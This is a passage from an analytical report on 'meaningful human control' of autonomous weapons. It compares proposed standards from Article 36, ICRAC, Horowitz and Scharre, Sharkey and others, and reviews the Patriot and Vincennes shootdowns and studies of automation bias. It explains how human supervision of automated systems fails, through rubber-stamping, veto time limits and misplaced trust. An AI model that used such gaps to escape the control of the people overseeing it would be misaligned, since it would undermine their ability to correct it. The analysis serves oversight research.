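Article 36 deliberately left "meaningful human control" vague because it wanted states to negotiate the content. UNIDIR noted that the laws of war contain other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the phrase a placeholder and tried to make it more precise.

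The control has to be human because the law is addressed to people. Article 36 argued that a weapon programmed to attack the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and that a commander has to anticipate that process when judging whether the attack is legal. In its 2013 paper, the organisation went further and said that the rules get their force from people who choose to follow them when they could do otherwise. That argument would apply however good the software became, but it will not persuade someone who cares mainly about civilian deaths and expects machines to cause fewer of them.

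"Control" is the most contested of the three words. According to UNIDIR, some people take it to mean that an operator monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. Others think designers can provide enough control by making the weapon reliable and predictable, which would mean a weapon could be under meaningful human control with nobody monitoring it.

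UNIDIR also noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what they wanted humans to control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, took "meaningful human control" to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. That can be stricter than requiring control over individual attacks, since a crew that switches Phalanx to automatic mode selects none of the gun's targets.

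### What counts as one attack?

Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks because commanders' legal duties apply to each attack. Nobody has to repeat the legal checks for every round in a burst of gunfire.

Suppose six armoured carriers are parked together in a field. A commander can study the field, decide that destroying the group is lawful and order six missiles. That is one attack with six strikes, because the same information about the surroundings covers all six vehicles. It could be one attack even if she used sensor-fuzed munitions and did not know which disc would hit which carrier.

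If the carriers are in six different villages, what she knows about one tells her little about the others. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a timely look at the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. So a person must judge each attack before the weapon begins it.

The difficult cases fall between the field and the six villages. Article 36 asked how far a group of vehicles could spread out before the commander knew too little to judge the attack, and conceded that existing law does not answer this. Article 36 did not propose a distance or a time limit.

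States could exploit this uncertainty. A government could, for example, send a weapon to search a whole province for a week and call the week a single attack. The commander might expect it to destroy 100 vehicles and kill ten civilians, and find that acceptable overall. But nine of the ten might die in one strike on an almost worthless lorry, which no commander could lawfully have approved by itself. Article 36 worried that large operations could be permissible on paper in this way while containing individual actions that break the law. It also doubted that national legal reviews of new weapons would prevent this, since the reviewers would be using legal terms whose meaning the weapons were changing.

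Roff wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the same meeting. The paper places the required control at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to make a legal judgement. Under this standard, approving a campaign does not give a general control of the attacks within it. This rules out the week-long search of a province but doesn't specify how large a tactical attack may be.

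### The four elements

In 2016 Article 36 replaced its three requirements with four "key elements". The first is technology that is predictable (people can expect it to respond in certain ways), reliable (it seldom fails, and does little harm when it does) and transparent (its ordinary users can understand how it works).

A weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its design. UNIDIR pointed out that a system that is predictable at sea may behave differently in a city. Even when people can predict what a weapon will do, they may not foresee the result, as with a Harpy that dives at a radar beside a block of flats.

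The second element is accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will operate. Knowing the weapon includes knowing what it might hit by mistake. Article 36 (2014) warned that a sensor-fuzed munition could mistake the heat of a tractor, lorry or school bus for that of an armoured vehicle. Neither manufacturers nor the states that owned such weapons had published which civilian objects matched the target profile or how they had tested for this.

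Information about the place gets worse as the area and the duration grow. If the captain doubled the length and width of her square and doubled the munition's flying time, she would need information on four times as much ground for twice as long. The setting also matters, so a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

The third element is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person has to decide to activate the weapon while the information is still current. If the weapon will operate for a long time, someone may also need to be able to stop it.

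The last element is accountability, which by then extended beyond the commander. Someone else may have supplied a faulty weapon or told her that an occupied village was empty. An investigation would probably start with her decision, but the fault may lie with someone else.

Each of these elements is a matter of degree. Article 36 said that each would need a test of how much is enough, but did not supply one. Later writers tried to fill this gap with graded scales and other conditions.

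### Before, during and after

Roff and Moyes used almost the same four elements but arranged them chronologically. Control before a conflict comes from design, development, purchasing and training. For example, engineers can make a weapon fail gradually instead of catastrophically, and its makers can supply guidance on where it will behave predictably. During the conflict, commanders use the weapon and the makers' guidance in a particular attack. Afterwards, a system of accountability deals with what went wrong.

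The division shows why neither good design nor a careful commander is enough alone. If the munition's target profile also fits tractors, the captain cannot correct it at 14:00 and may not even know. Even with a perfect profile, she would still have to find out whether there was a wedding in the orchard that afternoon, so design alone covers only the first stage of control.

For the last stage, Roff and Moyes wanted to treat weapons as tools, so that the existing law on commanders could apply. If that law was not enough, states could adapt ideas such as dereliction of duty or strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Roff had compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train the animal properly can be guilty of dereliction even though the animal acts by itself. Accountability also gives people who expect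 to answer for an attack a reason to prepare it carefully.

### Starting from existing weapons

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive on autonomous weapons, and Paul Scharre approached the question from the other direction. Working at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, they looked at how people already controlled weapons. Their cases included soldiers storming a building, pilots bombing targets that other people had chosen, ships firing at targets beyond the horizon and crews supervising automatic defences. They concluded that control had three components:

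1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the right training.

No single person needs to know everything. A pilot may bomb a building that lawyers, staff officers and commanders selected days earlier, and each person is responsible for their own part.

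Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy, and that such a definition probably misses what is new about autonomy. This is a good argument against demanding perfect knowledge, which soldiers have never had. It is weaker as evidence that existing weapons are under adequate control, since a weapon may have escaped controversy only because few people knew what it could hit. Article 36 also wanted to learn from existing weapons, but it first asked states to explain how they controlled them.

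They also disagreed about what the phrase was for. Article 36 wanted a treaty that explicitly required meaningful human control and prohibited weapons without it. In its *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’*, delivered in Geneva in April 2015, the organisation said it did not see the concept as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons, and thought it would be very hard to show that anyone controlled them. Horowitz and Scharre took no position on whether the phrase added a new rule or only described how to comply with existing ones. They counted automatic defences as controlled, because people set their rules, switch them on and supervise them.

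### Must someone be able to stop the attack?

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens after launch. ICRAC, the academics' group, proposed three minimum standards in May 2014, and Horowitz and Scharre were partly replying to them.

| | ICRAC (2014) | Article 36 (2016) | Horowitz and Scharre (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Full awareness of the target area, including changes since planning | Accurate information about the aim, weapon and context | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful |
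| Decision | Active thought, with time to deliberate | Timely judgement and action | Informed and conscious |
| Stopping an attack | Always possible, and quickly | Potential to intervene, which long attacks may require | Not required |
| Weapon and training | Not among the three standards | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Good design, testing and training |
| Accountability | Not among the three standards | Required | Expected to follow from the other conditions |

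Under all three accounts, pressing a fire button is not enough for meaningful human control, because the person must also know something about the attack and think about it. The accounts differ on whether that person must still be able to change the outcome after the weapon is launched.

Horowitz and Scharre replied that ICRAC's standard would outlaw some of the oldest weapons, since nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They are right that requiring every weapon to be recallable goes too far. If the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack required that, ordinary artillery would be illegal.

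A stone or a shell is a poor comparison for a weapon that searches for its target. A shell lands soon after firing, close to a place that somebody chose, whereas the Harpy searches for long enough that a bus could park beside the radar before the weapon finds it. Article 36's version accounts for this difference by tying the need for intervention to how long the weapon operates.

Roff and Moyes also loosened the requirement by writing that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to days, and that another system or process could intervene. This makes sense for a tank's active protection system, which reacts much faster than its crew can. But an automatic cut-out can check only for problems its designers foresaw. It enforces a decision people made earlier, without letting anyone reconsider it.

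The accounts would often lead to the same answer. None of them would let the captain launch her munition beside the village, because she knows too little about what it might hit. If she were hunting a warship in a small area of open sea with no civilian shipping, and the munition searched for only twenty minutes, Horowitz and Scharre could accept the attack and Article 36 probably could too. ICRAC could accept it only if she had a way to abort it. If the search lasted twelve hours, Horowitz and Scharre would have to ask whether her information was still good enough, and would often arrive at the same restrictions as Article 36.

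Horowitz and Scharre and Article 36 would disagree about a weapon such as the CAPTOR mine, moored for months in deep water where every submarine is likely to be an enemy. The navy might know enough when it lays the mine to judge any attack the mine could make, so Horowitz and Scharre's conditions could be met without a way to switch it off. Article 36 wanted a way to do so partly because a commander's intentions may change even if the surroundings do not, as they would after a ceasefire.

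## How can meaningful human control be turned into testable conditions?

Without thresholds for Article 36's four elements, two inspectors could examine the same weapon and disagree about whether anyone controlled it. Some proposals for clearer tests start from what the operator does, others from the weapon's task, the limits on its use, or the philosophy of responsibility.

### Five levels of supervision

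Sharkey adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines. He discussed it at length in *Staying in the loop* (2016) and condensed it for diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018):

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
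| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

The captain's remotely controlled drone is at level 1, her ten-second veto at level 4 and her loitering munition at level 5.

Sharkey rejects even level 3, where the weapon cannot fire without a person's approval, for psychological reasons. People reason partly by fast, automatic processes and partly by slow deliberation. When they reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour whatever someone has just suggested, and fail to consider what evidence is missing. An operator who expects to see fighters may mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. A man firing a gun may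 look like an enemy until a wider view shows that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. At level 3 the operator sees the machine's suggestion before forming a view. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Sharkey cites an experiment in which operators supervising missiles at this level did significantly worse when the computer's advice was wrong. Level 2 carries a similar danger if the program ranks its list of targets, because a hurried operator will tend to pick the top one.

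Level 4 adds a time limit, and the attack goes ahead if the operator is still unsure when time runs out. The law, by contrast, generally presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

An engineer can usually tell a weapon's level of human control from its design. Sharkey also splits ICRAC's three 2014 standards, on awareness, deliberation and the power to abort, into five conditions for the person in charge. These conditions are harder to test because he gives no measure of "full" awareness or "sufficient" time.

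People can also deliberate carefully and still be wrong. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay that favors certifying weapons over requiring human control of them, cites the NATO bombing of Belgrade in May 1999. American forces mistakenly hit the Chinese embassy with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. People had chosen the target. Sharkey's supporters could reply that the planners did not know what the building was, so they lacked the awareness that level 1 requires. They did lack it, but they believed they knew what the building was. The condition is of little use to a commander if he can discover only after the attack that he failed to meet it.

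A second problem is that the scale makes no exception for defence. Phalanx in automatic mode is at level 4 at best, so a navy that accepted the scale would have to switch that mode off, even with missiles seconds away. Sharkey would not accept a defensive purpose as an excuse. To show what short veto times lead to, he cites Patriot, a defensive system that killed three aircrew when it shot down the British and American aircraft in Iraq. Still, the scale treats a gun that fires at missiles over open sea the same as one that fires at vehicles in a town, though the danger to civilians is very different.

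### Rules that depend on the weapon's task

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They consider a uniform, strict rule too restrictive for some defensive systems. They also reject a Dutch proposal at the other extreme, under which commanders exercise enough control by planning the attack properly. Planning may be enough when the commander knows where the target is, but not when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may change during the search.

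They begin by asking what the person is there to do, and find three roles:

- Fail-safe: the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm.
- Accountability: if the weapon breaks the law, somebody meets the legal conditions for responsibility, including the intent or knowledge that criminal law requires.
- Moral agency: a person, not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

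The level of supervision has to be high enough for someone to fill all three roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules for working out that level. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. This includes whether it is defensive, whether it attacks people or vehicles with people inside, whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby, and whether it loiters, learns or works in a swarm. The "then" part is one of Sharkey's levels, which they alter slightly. At their level 4, the supervisor can override the weapon and abort the attack, but they don't mention a time limit.

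The default is level 1 or 2. A lower level is acceptable only if states have agreed internationally on an exception. The first three cases below are exceptions that the two authors suggest, and the fourth applies their rules to the captain:

| Weapon and use | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome, or the German MANTIS gun, against rockets and shells | Purely defensive | 4 |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone | Targets are people, but no civilians are present | At least 3 |
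| Attack on a target that people chose during planning | Operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed | 3 |
| Captain's loitering munition beside the village | Offensive, searches for its target, civilians nearby | 1 or 2 |

A person must approve the sentry gun's fire even where there are no civilians, because someone has to check whether the people in front of it are wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm need more human control because they are less predictable. The Harpy loiters and nobody can stop it after launch, so states could keep using it only if they agreed on a very broad exception to these requirements.

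Patriot is a hard case for the model. It is purely defensive, so it would seem to qualify for level 4, but it shot down friendly aircraft under that arrangement. The "where" part of a rule can address this because it covers friendly forces. States could allow level 4 against ballistic missiles in empty airspace and require approval when their own aircraft are flying nearby. Negotiators would have to think of that clause before an accident, and the strict default is useful because it applies to every situation they fail to foresee.

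Sharkey's objection to level 3 also remains, since an operator who only has to confirm a target may do so without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this through training and design. Operators would learn the weapon's limits and practise disagreeing with its proposals. The weapon would have to display its data in a form people can understand, along with the reasons for each target it proposes. The two admitted in 2019 that engineers could not yet get adequate explanations out of deep neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind most modern image recognition. Their model therefore gives a clearer way to choose the level of control a weapon needs than to check whether the operator is exercising that control.

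### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm where participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The organisers varied the targets, the sensors, the communication links and the presence of civilians. They concluded that probably no single combination of controls would suit every case.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, built on this exercise and proposed a test with two parts. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack, which means having a real influence on what the weapon does. Three kinds of measure help to achieve this:

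- Limits on the weapon: the type of target, how narrow the target profile is, the area and duration of the search, the number and type of munitions, and fail-safes such as self-destruction outside a set boundary.
- Control of the surroundings: exclusion zones at sea and in the air, or fences and warnings on land, to keep civilians away.
- Interaction between people and the weapon: supervision, the time and means to intervene, and training.

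More of one kind of control can partly make up for less of another. When many missiles approach a ship, they come too fast for a supervisor to judge each one, so the crew needs tighter limits on what the gun may fire at and where. If the enemy may jam the radio link, nobody should rely on being able to call the weapon back. A weapon that searches for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller search area.

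Such trading has limits. Weapons that attack people are likely to need supervision or remote control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and neither a fence nor a target profile accounts for that. Boulanin and colleagues say that if a person rubber-stamps the machine's choices, it is an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remotely controlled one.

A simple formula, which is not in their report, shows why they want to restrict the area of a search:

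Expected wrong attacks = protected objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of a false match

Suppose there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre around the captain's village, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for an armoured carrier. Both figures are invented. The result then depends on the size of the square:

| Side of square | Area | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
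|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 km² | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 4 km (the captain's) | 16 km² | 80 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10 km | 100 km² | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 20 km | 400 km² | 2,000 | 2 | 86% |

An error rate that sounds very low produces two wrong attacks on average if the weapon checks enough vehicles.

The calculation assumes that the vehicles are spread evenly, that none enters or leaves, and that the weapon checks each one once. It also assumes that every check has the same, independent chance of error, and that the weapon has enough warheads to attack everything it matches. The captain's munition has only one warhead, so it can make at most one wrong attack, and it makes none if it finds the real carrier first. The last column is therefore an upper limit for her.

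Real searches would often be worse. If one complete set of vehicles drove away during the two hours and another replaced it, the expected number of errors would double. Errors may also cluster. If most farms in the district have the same model of tractor and its outline resembles the carrier's, the software may mistake nearly all of these tractors for carriers.

Each kind of measure lowers one factor in the calculation. An exclusion zone lowers the density of civilian vehicles, a boundary limits the area, and a narrower profile makes false matches rarer. A supervisor who caught half the false matches in time would halve the expected number of wrong attacks. The surroundings can matter more than the size of the area. In 400 square kilometres of sea with one fishing boat per 100 square kilometres, the same error rate gives 0.004 expected wrong attacks, slightly fewer than in the smallest square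 near the village.

The main weakness of this approach is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Boulanin and colleagues do not say whether an 8% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is compatible with "reasonable certainty", and the answer surely depends on the purpose of the attack. The formula also leaves out people standing near a genuine carrier, so a low result does not make an attack lawful. Commanders would also need a realistic false-match rate, which manufacturers rarely publish and enemies will try to raise.

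In their report, Boulanin and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that states express new rules as limits on particular types of weapon, on how and where people use them, and on supervision. States would have to choose the numbers. For example, if a rule allowed a weapon to search at most four square kilometres for at most twenty minutes, an inspector could check it even if lawyers still disagreed about what certainty means.

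### Tracking and tracing

An error rate measures how often a weapon hits the wrong thing, but not whether its behaviour results from anyone's decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, approached control through the latter question. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of when people are responsible for what they do.

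Fischer and Ravizza were responding to the old worry that nobody is responsible for anything if genes, upbringing and brain chemistry cause our actions. They argued that people can still be responsible as long as they have "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to do it, because the fear does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person responds to reasons but does not meet the second requirement, because the reasons are somebody else's.

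A process can be your own even if part of it lies outside your head. If you knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin, the coin is part of how you decide, and you cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act. They then turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions that apply to people and machines together.

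They call the condition about reasons tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To make this precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. A system for detecting children near a target tracks their presence only if both of these are true:

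- If children were there, the system would report them.
- If no children were there, it would not.

A good record in tests is not enough, because the system may be relying on something other than what it is meant to detect. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. But most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow, and it had learned to recognise the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

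This suggests testing whether a weapon behaves differently when something that ought to matter changes. With the captain's munition, testers could replace the carrier with a similarly shaped tractor, park a bus next to the carrier, or have the crew climb out with their hands up. If the munition dives every time, it does not track the reasons that should have stopped the attack.

The second condition, tracing, corresponds to the requirement that the process be the person's own. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to be in control at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. For a weapon, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

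Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the tracing condition can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one person has both the necessary understanding and the sense of responsibility, so nobody satisfies the condition. This is stricter than the view of Horowitz and Scharre, who accepted each person in the chain answering for their own part. It is also easy to test, at least roughly, by questioning the people involved before the weapon is in use.

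The condition also led Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven to disagree with Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), which criticises the debate for focusing on the machine and neglecting the human decision to use it. According to them, Roorda thinks commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures properly can keep enough control, even if nobody is involved when the weapon attacks. They agree that a person can be in control from a distance and ahead of time. But they doubt that a commander whom the procedure makes responsible could understand everything it would require her to know, including how the weapon will behave in that particular place and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

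### Whose reasons?

The most serious objection to tracking is that it does not settle whose reasons count. They could be those of the operator, the commander, the designers or the legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this. They also accept the awkward consequence that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon does what she wants and she knows she is responsible. They reply that control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient. This position is consistent and puts the blame in the right place, but it means that the requirement does not protect civilians by itself.

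Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to resolve an ambiguity in existing work to make it easier for designers to use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out tasks for people, discusses the argument that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that justify an action, and not just the motives of the person in charge. This changes the verdict on the unlawful attack. The commander does not have meaningful control of the weapon, because it responds to her motives but not to the reasons against attacking. The requirement protects civilians better, but testers must now decide what would justify an attack before they can apply it.

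*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also separates near-term reasons from more distant ones, and says a system can track the first perfectly while failing to track the second. Suppose the captain's munition finds the carrier she wanted, but ten minutes after a ceasefire. Its behaviour matches her immediate intention but not the political purpose behind her orders. A test that compared its behaviour only with her last command would miss this failure.

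### Measuring control in cars

Researchers have started to measure tracking and tracing in partly automated cars, which are much easier to study than weapons. As with a supervised weapon, a person remains responsible while a machine performs most of the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied the two conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They found gaps between what drivers expected and what the cars did, and that drivers inconsistently followed the rules for using the system, but their method did not produce a score that a car could pass or fail.

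In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road, overtaking slower traffic. In each of eight automated trials, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened.

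In half of these trials, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the others, the driver took over completely by turning it with more than a slight force, and the automation gradually resumed steering after the driver had let go for a second. After each trial, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The statements came from four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing.

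The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. In their comments, drivers said they felt less in control when the car resisted them or had different intentions, and more in control when it nudged them in the direction they already wanted to go. The finding is useful because a car can record steering forces continuously, whereas drivers can't fill in a questionnaire while driving.

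George and colleagues present this only as preliminary evidence for their method. The drivers were all students or researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36, and they knew from the instructions that the automation might fail. The ratings also measure how much control drivers feel they have rather than how much they actually have, so a driver may give a high rating even when the car is heading for a motorcyclist she has not seen.

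With a weapon, that difference could be fatal. The captain with the ten-second veto has no steering wheel to push against, so researchers would need another way to observe her control. They could plant false matches among the real ones, like the motorcyclists in the simulator, and count how many she stops.

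## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

Air defence crews have already faced false matches in war, with a minute or less to decide. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. People were in or on the loop each time. Official inquiries recorded what the systems showed and what the crews could have checked, so these cases are unusually good evidence about supervision.

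### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the coded query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

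*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, explains why the screen was wrong. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many models available worldwide, but the inquiry board thought they should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as the aircraft began its descent. A reply to the query would have prevented the mistake, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.

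The Patriot crew had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Coalition aircraft also answered a second, unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board listed this "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. People decided to launch, and they followed the rules of engagement. US Central Command called the launch "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

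The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference. The board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

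### An order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, says they apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April the check triggered the next accident. In Hawley's account, Patriot showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and instead found and hit an F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

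Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. When a second battery also detected a missile, everyone became more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. In this version people meant to fire, while in Hawley's the director did not realise that the order would cause a launch. Central Command's summary does not explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. The false track Hawley describes would explain it, though he gives his account from memory and is openly sympathetic to the crews.

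On either account, several people were involved between the radar detection and the launch, but none of them could independently check the target. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, but it was not real confirmation if the same interference or software had misled both batteries.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

American Patriot units engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so a crew that trusted the system was right about four times in five. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the defence against missiles a substantial success. It also counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

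Those numbers make the same two mistakes look either common or extremely rare:

- Share of engagements against friendly aircraft: 2 ÷ 11 = 18%
- Share of friendly sorties shot down: 2 ÷ 41,000 = 0.005%

When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile. It would raise about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half of all alarms would be false. A person who approves each shot improves on the machine only if she can tell the false alarms from the real ones. The people who shot down the Tornado had very little to go on beyond the machine's classification and the lack of a transponder signal.

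### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the Vincennes had much better information. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. He was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was within about ten miles.

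Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the airliner correctly, but what some of the crew reported or later remembered was very different:

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nautical miles | 6,160 feet, civilian transponder code | Military code, possible F-14 fighter |
| 25 to 20 nautical miles | Still climbing, above 8,000 feet | Starting to descend |
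| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around the time of firing | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The mistaken identity began when an operator queried the airliner and picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had to move the area being queried by hand as the airliner flew away from the airport. The operator announced an F-14, and nearly everyone accepted the identification. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

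The sailor who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a screen that showed it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the same data in front of him and did not check it. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything", and said he had reacted to people he considered reliable. The ship's own radio warnings to the aircraft gave the plane's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Medical experts whom the Navy consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced of a threat reject information that doesn't fit it.

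The Navy's historian, Cox (2018), offers a more mechanical explanation in *The Fog of War*. He writes that the ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The computer then switched to the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was using for the airliner, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

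The investigation's timeline partly supports this. A member of the crew briefly called up track 4474 while it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed another sailor remembered for the airliner. But the investigators could not explain the reports of a descent, so Cox is more certain than the evidence allows. Senior officers also disagreed about how much those reports mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it was decisive.

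The shootdown shows that people can misread correct data under stress, even when they make every important decision themselves. It is a poor example of people obeying a machine, because Aegis did not identify the airliner as a fighter or recommend shooting it down. Letting the computer decide might not have saved the passengers, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and a rule to fire at anything unidentified that approached the ship might have killed them too. If Cox is right about the track numbers, an automatic function also contributed to the crew's mistake.

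A clearer case of misplaced trust occurred aboard the Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

Researchers can measure how often operators catch a machine's mistakes by running experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice. Accidents don't show this rate, because a shot that somebody stopped rarely leads to an inquiry.

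In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments showed it was wrong. These effects are very large, but students in a laboratory had little experience and little at stake.

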